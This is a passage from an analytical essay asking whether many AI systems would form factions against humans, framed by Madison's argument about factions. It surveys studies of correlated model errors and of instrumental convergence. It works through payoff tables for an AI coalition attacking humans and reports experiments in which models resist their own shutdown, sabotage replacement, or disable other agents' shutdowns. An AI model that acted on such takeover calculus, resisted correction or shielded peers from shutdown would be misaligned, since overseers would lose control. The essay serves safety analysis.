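Madison relied on the state governments to help scattered citizens act together. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) proposes something similar for computing, a federation of local operators who answer to their communities, with users able to move to another provider and take their data. Moving helps only if the other provider's system is not part of the same combination, and leaving does not stop a system from harming those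 who stay. Stopping it would take governments, courts or other bodies that can act together quickly and do not depend on the same AI systems to find out whether anything is wrong.

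## Would many AI systems have many different interests?

Madison assumed that a larger republic would contain more interests, because more territory brings in different crops, trades and sects. Adding AI systems does not add interests in the same way, because a million new copies of a model may have the same goals as the existing ones.

### Copies, models, developers and principals

Suppose two companies each train one model and run 500,000 copies of it for 10,000 business customers. There would be a million running copies and 20,000 principals (the people or organisations the systems work for), but only two models and two developers. If every copy served its principal faithfully, the copies' aims would be as varied as those of the 20,000 businesses. But misaligned goals would probably come from training, so copies of the same model could share them even while working for different businesses.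 The million copies might then have only two misaligned goals among them, or one if the companies trained their models in much the same way.

The real market has more developers than that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. The frontier models it lists came from nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers.

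Such counts give a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. Economists correct for this by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared market shares, which gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market equally concentrated. In a hypothetical market where three of the 21 providers each had 30 per cent of all use and the other 18 split the rest equally, that number would be only 3.7. A market can therefore have many providers and still be concentrated.

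### The effective number of interests

Even developers of equal size may produce similar systems. The effective number of interests is how many independent interests a group amounts to once the similarity of its members is allowed for:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of systems and r is the average correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this formula because a pollster learns less from interviewing ten members of one family than ten strangers. Averaging N unrelated answers divides their variance by N, but correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (N − 1)r. The formula divides N by this factor to give the number of unrelated answers whose average has the same variance.

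| Number of systems | Effective number if r = 0.05 | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 3.3 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many systems there are. A thousand systems amount to about 20 independent ones if r is 0.05 and about 3 if r is 0.3. In the earlier model of groups voting on an oppressive plan, three independent groups passed it 35 per cent of the time, so a thousand systems with a correlation of 0.3 would give little protection.

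The formula gives every system equal weight and uses one average correlation for all pairs, which can hide how the systems divide. Suppose a thousand systems form two blocs of 500, with perfect agreement inside each bloc and no correlation between them. Their effective number is 2, the same as if there were no blocs and every pair had a correlation of 0.5. The formula therefore can't distinguish two rival blocs, which might check each other, from a thousand loosely similar systems, which might drift the same way.

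Correlations between pairs also do not determine how often all the systems act together, as Chen proves. Suppose three systems are each willing to join a plan half the time, with no correlation between any two. These facts are consistent with all three being willing at the same time in a quarter of cases, or never. Similarly, in the earlier model of a common passion, two groups could look almost independent while a large society was in serious danger.

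Above all, r has to measure whether systems would favour the same plan against humans. Nobody has measured that, though researchers have measured whether models make the same mistakes, give similar answers and state similar preferences.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because good exam questions include a tempting wrong answer. But models from the same company agreed more often than others,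 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent had no interviews, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms. Some of this agreement may be correct, because some applicants are unsuitable.

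The link between accuracy and similar mistakes matters most for the future, because developers are trying to make models more accurate. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers doubted that a different architecture would be enough to restore variety.

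Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged the logical relation between the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models amounted to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. Models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Kohli estimates that ten human judges, who are not fully independent either, amount to between four and six independent judges.

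Newer models show a similar pattern. In Chen's test, all 67 models failed 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 models' judgments of true-or-false claims, which they read from the models' internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. By Kish's formula, choosing every model from a different family would raise the ceiling on the effective number of models only from 2.8 to 3.8.

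### Do they give similar answers to open questions?

Exam questions have one right answer, so good models tend to answer them alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead gave more than 70 models 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers from each model to each request and measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. For the metaphor, most answers from 25 models compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

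Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers are hard to interpret without a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all the similarity. But nobody has collected human answers to the same requests to show whether people would be more varied.

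The river did appear in 80 per cent of the answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. Since a user can change this habit with one sentence, it is weak evidence of a fixed interest.

### Do their preferences converge?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring interests. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". From these choices they estimated how highly each model ranked each event.

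Larger models had more consistent rankings. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three events formed a cycle, in which a model prefers one event to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Mazeika and colleagues also reported that more capable models had more similar rankings. If those rankings guided action, this would weaken Madison's argument as applied to AI, because the most powerful systems would have the least varied interests.

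The main criticism is that the method forces models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two scales for rating countries. A four-point scale without a neutral option produced a clear order of favourites, but the order largely disappeared on a five-point scale that included one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that their preference depended on the circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, even the most decisive model gave such answers 48 per cent of the time, and some models gave them almost every time.

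The forced choices are not random, though. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. A model may have weak but regular leanings that appear only when it has to choose. Such leanings may not affect what it does, and the study is mainly about a gap between stated preferences and behaviour. Two models can also hold opposite rankings with perfect consistency, so consistency within each model does not imply agreement between them.

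### Similar answers are not shared goals

Similar errors and metaphors show that models learned from similar material, but not that they have the same goals, or any goals beyond the task at hand. Two chess programs, for example, can use the same openings and make the same blunders while each plays to beat the other. So it would be a mistake to put Kohli's 0.39 into the formula and conclude that the world's AI systems amount to 2.6 interests.

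The similarity still matters, because whatever gives models the same blind spots might also give them the same unintended goals. Similar systems may also react to an event in the same way at the same time, as debtors in distant states did in the 1780s.

Other influences make models differ. Developers write different rules for their models' character and conduct. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) compares two of these documents. OpenAI's document bars its models from pursuing self-preservation or resources as ends in themselves but does not define the "self." Anthropic's document describes its model Claude as a character that an underlying network produces and leaves open how the two are related. Owners then adapt models to rival purposes. Two banks may use the same model for trading, but each bank's system gains when it outguesses the other's.

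Models also behave differently. In *Mind the Gap*, small models from Mistral avoided taking sides in nearly every practical scenario, while Meta's Llama models usually chose a side. Among Kohli's nine judges, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. But neither similar nor different behavior proves whether models share the same goals.

### What would an AI system try to preserve?

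A system's interests also depend on what it treats as itself. If someone deletes one running copy of a model, a system that identifies with that copy loses everything, but a system that identifies with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) is unharmed as long as the weights are still stored somewhere.

Hao and Ho tested whether this makes a difference. For each of five openly available models, they trained separate versions to identify with the running instance, the weights, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated only what "I" refers to and when it ends. They removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a desire, an intention or a value judgment. They then gave the models hypothetical choices, such as whether to approve a maintainer's plan to delete the weights.

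The table gives averages across the five models. The second column shows how much more often each version rejected a plan to end the thing it identified with, compared with the original model.

| What the model learned to identify with | Increase in rejections (percentage points) | Answered that an identical copy was itself | Approved replacement by an identical copy | Approved making a copy of itself |
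|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| Running instance | 52 | 0% | 11% | 24% |
| Weights | 45 | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| Model family | 27 | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | 8 | 80% | 95% | 43% |
| Preferences | 24 | 83% | 84% | 45% |

The training did not make the models resist every change. For instance, a version that identified with its family became more willing to accept changes to its weights or its goal.

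These differences could change how many interests a population of AI systems has. If a million copies of a model each identify with their own running instance, they have a million separate stakes, much like Madison's citizens, though each would still want to avoid being switched off. If they identify with their weights, they share one stake, and any copy might give itself up for the rest. Systems that identify with a family could side with older and newer models from the same developer. Systems that identify with a goal could side with any system that shares it, whoever built it.

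The original models came closest to having no such loyalty. They almost never answered that an identical copy was themselves, and they approved replacement by an unrelated model slightly more often than replacement by a copy. In another scenario, the models chose how to train a more capable successor. The original models chose to make it follow the human operator in 96 per cent of responses, while versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as their own continuation in 43 to 48 per cent. But when following the operator was not an option, the original models chose to pass on their current preferences in 98 per cent of responses.

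This evidence comes from answers to a questionnaire. No model in the study could copy itself or resist deletion, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, on a small set of 1,200 short dialogues about what a model is. Even so, that training was enough to change which losses the model objected to. A developer could therefore accidentally give all its systems a common interest by the way it describes them.

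### Will AI systems be aligned or misaligned together?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably all be aligned to about the same degree. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies, and most other organisations would pay to use it rather than train their own. Competitors would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and the new systems could inherit the old ones' goals.

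If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned systems would seldom exist at the same time, so people could not count on aligned systems to oppose misaligned ones. Misaligned systems could easily cooperate and all wait for the best moment to act, so people might get no warning from an early, failed attempt.

One critic replied that systems could share a design and still differ in alignment, since developers fine-tune them on different data for different tasks. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system would mostly change which task it does and leave its underlying goals alone. Hao and Ho's results give the critic some support, because brief fine-tuning changed what the models tried to protect. But Hao and Ho designed that fine-tuning to change the models' idea of themselves, and ordinary training for accounting or customer service might not have the same effect.

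Critics also doubted that misaligned systems would share the same wrong goals. Training can go wrong in many ways, and if the results were random, each misaligned system might have a different goal. Hubinger expected training to favour simpler versions of the goals developers intended, so that similar training would go wrong in similar ways. The studies of correlated errors fit this view, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, but shared wrong answers on exams are only weak evidence of shared wrong goals.

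Another objection was that similarity does not guarantee cooperation. Humans are very similar and still fight wars, and even two identical systems could conflict if each wanted resources for itself. Hubinger agreed that AI systems might have such goals, but expected the systems to be much more alike than humans are.

Events since 2020 have partly contradicted Hubinger's argument. At least nine companies now train frontier models, so competitors have not simply rented the first one. But the more important part of the argument was that competitors would imitate one another's methods, and their models make similar mistakes, which suggests that this may be right.

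Similarity is not always a danger. If all AI systems were well aligned, they could be identical without forming a faction, because their common aim would not conflict with anyone's rights. Suppose each of 20 systems has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, there is only a 12 per cent chance that all 20 are aligned, but almost no chance that all are misaligned. If the systems are always either all aligned or all misaligned, the chances are 90 per cent and 10 per cent. This second case is preferable if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, while independence is preferable if aligned systems could contain a few misaligned ones.

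## Would shared instrumental interests unite AI systems that have different goals?

Two AI systems with completely different goals could still need the same things to achieve them. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell insurance both need computing power, and neither can pursue its goal after being deleted. These shared instrumental interests might give them a common motive to act against humans.

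### Why different goals may require the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he expected it to resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program this behaviour, because staying switched on and gaining computing power would help the robot win games. Omohundro defined such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

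*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the idea instrumental convergence and lists five things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove anything that threatened it.

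Bostrom qualified his argument in two ways that matter for a world of many AI systems. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with its goals continues. He also thought that an agent competing with others of similar power might not find it worthwhile to expand. He wrote that rivals complicate the argument "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", so his case was clearest for a single dominant system.

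#### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In their model, as described in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down now or carry on and then settle permanently in one of three other states. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four endings in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so carrying on is best in the other 18. If there were 99 other endings instead of three, shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of the assignments.

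Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting in *s*, and E is the average over possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If the reward for each ending is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among three endings has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers, while an agent that has shut down has a power of 0.5.

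More generally, the theorems show that if one choice leaves open every kind of future that another does, and more, it will be the better choice under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards as the other. Clark reports that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the result also covers many agents that choose imperfectly, and that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that it applies to goals an agent learns in training.

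All these results come from counting possible goals, not from observing real systems. The original theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action, and it treats everything after shutdown as a single state. It gives equal weight to every shuffling of the rewards, although developers do not choose goals that way.

### How strong would these interests be?

Several philosophers doubt that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take time they would rather spend on other things. Likewise, an AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to acquire resources.

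Gallow then imagines a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. For any set of desires that makes one option better than another, there is a mirror-image set that makes it worse, so in a choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the rational one. Gallow finds no better than even odds that such an agent would choose to promote its own survival or acquire resources. The agent does have some weaker biases towards options that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or allow more choices later. In one illustration with three options, it picks the one that leaves least to chance about 38 per cent of the time, compared with 33 and 29 per cent for the others.

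The bias towards more choices partly agrees with Turner's theorems, and Gallow accepts that it may sometimes favour survival. The results differ mainly because the two agents can care about different things. Turner's agent gets rewards only from the states it passes through, and in that model nothing changes after shutdown. Gallow's agent can care about everything that happens, including which choice it makes and how the world goes on without it.

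If Gallow is right about random desires, a large population of systems with such desires would seldom agree on resisting shutdown, and Madison's argument would work well. But developers train systems to complete tasks, and shutdown usually prevents them from doing so. Gallow mentions this concern and sets it aside, but it makes random desires a poor model of real systems for either side of the argument.

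Clark argues that if a goal takes time to achieve and the system's own work helps achieve it, shutting the system down early makes success less likely. Any such system has some reason to prefer that humans be less likely to overrule it, whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't depend on how common different goals are. Clark makes an exception for a system that is unsure of its goal or expects human correction to help it, since it may have good reason to accept being overruled. He also grants that a system with a reason to resist won't necessarily do so, because resisting has drawbacks, and complying or making itself indispensable may have fewer.

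Another objection is that a system might want power, but not enough to do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that their agents would gather resources at others' expense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but do not obliterate every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

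How much a system would gain from acquiring resources or power also depends on how long its goals last. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating resources for better chess. Similarly, a system whose goals all end this afternoon would gain little from a takeover that takes years.

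These objections make the instrumental interests look weaker but don't rule them out. Most AI systems that work on long tasks would still have some reason to avoid shutdown and to want more resources. They would therefore share an interest, but they could form an oppressive majority only if that interest outweighed whatever else its members care about.

### Like interests and common interests

Wanting the same thing can make enemies as easily as allies. King Francis I of France is supposed to have joked that he and his rival, Emperor Charles V, agreed completely because both wanted Milan. They had "like" interests, meaning that each wanted the same sort of thing for himself. Two towns on a river that floods, by contrast, have a "common" interest in a dam upstream, because the same dam protects both.

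Resources are a like interest. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they will compete for energy if each project might fail without enough of it. AI systems that all want computing power are in the same position. Wanting the same resource gives them no reason to trust one another, though they might still cooperate to take resources from someone else.

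AI systems with different goals could have a common interest in ending humans' power to shut them down. If humans could no longer shut down any AI system, every system would be free of that danger, and one system's freedom would not reduce another's. But each system might prefer that humans could still shut down all the others.

| What an AI system might want | What happens to the other systems if it succeeds | Kind of interest |
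|---|---|---|
| More computing power or energy | They have less | Like |
| An exemption from shutdown for itself | They are still at risk, and may face a stronger rival | Like |
| An end to humans' power to shut down any system | They are free of the same danger | Common, unless that power also protects them from one another |

The last row depends on whether humans or rival systems pose the greater threat to each system. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance a year of being shut down by humans, but humans also keep the systems from attacking one another. If a system would otherwise face a 15 per cent chance a year of being destroyed by a rival, it would be safer accepting human control. Madison predicted that Rhode Island's factions would make a similar choice.

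Humans can also weaken the common interest by treating each system separately. A promise to keep any system that behaves well gives each one something of its own to lose by joining a revolt. If humans instead announced that they would delete every AI system next month, all the systems would have the same reason to resist at the same time.

### Ruthenis's case for an alliance

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that humans could not rely on misaligned AI systems to check one another, even if the systems' goals conflict. The usual argument is that superintelligent systems could cooperate by predicting one another's decisions or inspecting one another's code. Ruthenis finds this plausible but unnecessary, because people who hate each other already cooperate to exploit weaker people, as rival oligarchs do within a country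 and rival empires did in their colonies.

According to Ruthenis, this happens because the strong can negotiate with one another more easily than the weak can negotiate with anyone. In the essay's main example, two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a small tribe. They hate each other much more than they hate the tribe, so a clever tribe member offers to help one nation trap the other. That nation considers the offer, which is sensible. But the two nations meet each other many times before the next meeting with the tribe. Hints of the offer leak out as they bargain, which makes the other nation suspicious and the trap less likely to work. The other nation then makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two agree to exploit the tribe together.

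Humans would be in the tribe's position. They might offer an AI system a little more of what it wants in return for its help, but another system could offer it a much larger share of what humans own. The systems would have no reason to include humans in the deal, because that would leave less for each of them.

The argument is more convincing about why humans might do badly in negotiations among more capable parties than about whether those parties would agree with one another. One commenter replied that colonial powers mostly competed, and Ruthenis asked in response how often the colonised peoples ended up better off. The colonial cases described earlier support both points.

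The same commenter thought that AI systems would probably differ in how far they shared human values. Those that partly shared them could form a natural coalition with humans, as the Allies did against the Axis powers, while the others would form a coalition out of necessity. This would restore some of the variety that Madison wanted. But Clark argues that even a system that values human welfare might want to weaken human control. It could prefer that people never overrule it, so it might defend them from attack but also join other systems in resisting shutdown.

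Another commenter objected that AI systems need not have the opportunity to plot. Companies could run each system as a service that answers one request and then forgets it. The system might check a hospital patient's treatment plan, then assess a building without remembering the patient. This would be a strong safeguard, but it is harder to apply to agents that work on a project for days and need to remember what they have done.

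### When would joining pay?

An example with illustrative figures shows what an alliance would depend on. Suppose four AI systems each hold 5 per cent of the world's resources, and humans hold the other 80 per cent. If the systems attack together, they either win and divide everything equally, getting 25 per cent each, or lose and get nothing. With a 0.6 chance of success, each system's expected share is 0.6 × 25 = 15 per cent, three times what it has now. The table also shows what happens if the fighting destroys half of all resources.

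| Chance of success | Expected share if nothing is destroyed | Expected share if fighting destroys half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 2.5% |

Each system compares these figures with the 5 per cent it already has. If an attack would destroy nothing, it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 0.2. If it would destroy half the resources, the chance has to be above 0.4. The systems don't need to share goals, so having different goals gives no protection in this example.

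The attack is attractive mainly because humans own so much. If humans held only 5 per cent and the systems held 23.75 per cent each, certain victory would raise each system's share by only 1.25 percentage points, and attacking with a 0.6 chance of victory would be a bad gamble. The systems therefore have less reason to rob humans as humans become poorer, but they still have reason to escape shutdown for as long as humans can shut them down.

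#### A tolerable status quo

The example so far assumes that each system's 5 per cent share is safe. If a system thinks there is an even chance that humans will shut it down anyway, its expected share without an attack is only 2.5 per cent. An attack with a 0.2 chance of success would then raise its expected share if nothing was destroyed, and leave it unchanged if half was destroyed. A system that instead expects trade to raise its share to 10 per cent would refuse a destructive war with a 0.6 chance of success, because its expected share from the war would be only 7.5 per cent.

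Whether fighting is worthwhile also depends on how much extra resources help a system achieve its goal. Suppose a system needs four times the resources to achieve twice as much. Going from 5 to 25 per cent would multiply its achievements by about 2.2, and a 0.6 chance of that is still worth taking. Going from 5 to 12.5 per cent would multiply them by only about 1.6, and a 0.6 chance of that is slightly worse than doing nothing. A system whose goal needs only 4 per cent of the world's resources would have no reason to fight for more, unless it might otherwise lose what it had.

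A tolerable status quo may only postpone an attack. An AI system that expects an attack's chance of success to rise from 0.2 to 0.6 over the next few years has reason to cooperate now and reconsider later. Treating AI systems well therefore protects humans best if humans also keep that chance low.

#### Free-riding

A system might prefer to let the others take the risk. Suppose that if one of the four stays out, the chance of success falls only from 0.6 to 0.55, and it still gets an equal share of the winnings. If the attack fails, it keeps its 5 per cent because it took no part. By staying out, it can expect 0.55 × 25 + 0.45 × 5 = 16 per cent, compared with 15 per cent from joining, so if all four reason this way, nobody attacks.

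The winners could withhold resources from a system that did not help, but they could not easily withhold freedom from shutdown if they had destroyed humans' ability to shut anything down. So systems are tempted to free-ride on the common interest in avoiding shutdown, but the like interest in resources can be used to reward those that take part. Olson's theory also suggests that four systems could cooperate this way more easily than four thousand.

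#### Fear of the later division

The equal division is the most doubtful assumption, because nobody may be left to enforce it once humans have lost. Suppose the winners fight until one of them owns the remaining half of the original resources. Four equally strong systems would each have a one-in-four chance of winning this second war, so each could still expect 0.6 × 0.25 × 50 = 7.5 per cent. But a weak system with a 5 per cent chance of winning it could expect only 1.5 per cent, so it would do better to keep the 5 per cent it has under humans.

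The weakest member therefore has a reason to warn humans. If fighting destroys half of everything, the whole alliance can expect only 0.6 × 50 = 30 per cent. Three of the systems need at least 5 per cent each to prefer an attack, so they cannot promise the fourth more than 15 per cent on average. Humans could outbid them by raising the fourth system's share to 16 per cent, giving up 11 of their own 80 percentage points. If fighting destroys nothing, the three could promise the fourth up to 45 per cent, and humans would have to give up more than half of what they own to outbid them.

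This works only if the fourth system believes that humans will keep their promise, and if humans can tell a true warning from a false one. Ruthenis's argument is strongest here, because systems that understand one another better than they understand humans may trust one another's offers more. These figures concern only whether the systems would want to organise, not whether they could do so by making such promises binding.

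### Do current models protect themselves?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models favour their own survival. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents decisions about themselves, such as whether to carry out their own shutdown, hand their work to a replacement or report their own mistakes. The agents used simulated tools, so the researchers could check what the agents did as well as what they said. The study covered 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

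The agents delayed, resisted or tried to prevent the outcome their principal needed in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 trials, and in 70 per cent of those cases it did not happen. The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More capable models did not consistently have higher rates, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest after Gemini 4 Argon. This counts against the idea that greater intelligence alone will make self-preservation more common, though developers may have trained these models specifically to accept human control.

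The models resisted most, in 69 per cent of trials, when someone asked them to give up access to systems or computing power. That fits the prediction about resources, but an agent also needs this access to finish its work. The share of trials in which the agent resisted and the outcome did not happen fell from 24 to 12 per cent when the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion. This supports the idea that agents resist less when the status quo is more tolerable.

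Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what the decision would harm. Comparing the two scenarios in each pair helps show what the agents were protecting.

| The agent's task | Situations compared | How often it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples for training a tool that detects deception | The tool will monitor the agent, or another agent or a person | 21%, or 7% |
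| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion, or changes nothing | 24%, or 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes, or does not | 54%, or 10% |
| Choose which services survive a cost cut | The cut removes an ordinary tool, or the agent | 64%, or 51% |

In the first two tasks, agents were more likely to act against their instructions when they themselves stood to lose. But in the third they mostly protected the clinic, and in the last they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves (64 against 51 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant). Much of what looks like self-preservation may therefore be a general reluctance to remove something useful, which would not give AI systems a common interest against humans.

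The other study, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), tested an older set of 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model saw the same test scores twice, first while playing a system in use that might be replaced by a better one, and then while playing the proposed replacement. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but recommended replacing it when it played the new one.

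The rates ranged from 3.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. According to the abstract, most instruction-tuned models exceeded 60 per cent, but in the detailed results only five of the 23 models did. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 percentage points better, an improvement small enough to allow excuses such as the cost of switching.

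A model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would score high on this test, so the test measures role-playing as well as any interest in survival. Zhang and colleagues' study is better evidence about behaviour because its agents could act on their decisions. But its scenarios are also artificial, and two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read described nearly every trial as a test.

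In the version of Migliarini and colleagues' experiment most relevant to Madison's argument, models played themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. GPT-5.1 also preferred its own successor to rivals from other companies. If models acted on such preferences, they might form a faction for each developer, and these factions could check one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

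### Do they protect one another?

An AI system might also protect others when it gains nothing from doing so. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) reported such behaviour in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested eight models current around the start of 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In their scenarios, a model learned about its past dealings with another AI agent, then received a task whose instructions, if followed, would lead to that agent's shutdown.

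Nobody told the models to protect the other agent, but all eight sometimes did, for example by giving it false marks or disabling the shutdown. Rates of such behaviour reached 99 per cent in some conditions. The models protected cooperative agents more, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more when another agent was present.

A later replication with five of the models confirmed that peer-preservation occurs and is usually stronger towards cooperative agents. The size of the effect was less reliable, and one model's results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. In one family of models, larger versions generally showed less of the behaviour.

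The replication also tested whether the models were loyal to AI in particular. The researchers kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the other agent with a human employee, who would lose their job if the model gave them a low mark. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected AI agents and human colleagues. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result does not suggest a strong preference for other AI systems.

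Results on newer models are limited. In some scenarios, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to shut down a related one, such as its own assistant or another copy of the same model. When agents resisted, they intervened directly in 70 per cent of cases, for instance by cancelling the shutdown. They may have acted out of loyalty to copies or a wish to keep a useful assistant, and the result is only weak evidence of how a model would treat a rival company's system.

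If models protect one another out of something like fellow-feeling, their motive would be a passion in Madison's sense, not an interest. Calculations about shares and risks would then no longer predict what they do. They might defend a useless ally at a loss, whereas a system acting from interest should abandon it.

But a passion that extends equally to human colleagues is a poor basis for a faction against humans. A system that hesitates to let anyone fire a colleague may also hesitate to help other systems harm people. The passion could still be dangerous in a narrower way, because systems with no hostility towards humans may protect a harmful AI system that people need to shut down.

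## Could AI systems with a common interest organise to act on it?

AI systems that would all gain from acting against humans would still have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep to it. Madison expected four things to hinder an unjust majority at this stage: distance, the number of people who had to agree, their ignorance of their own strength, and their distrust of one another.

### Madison's obstacles among AI systems

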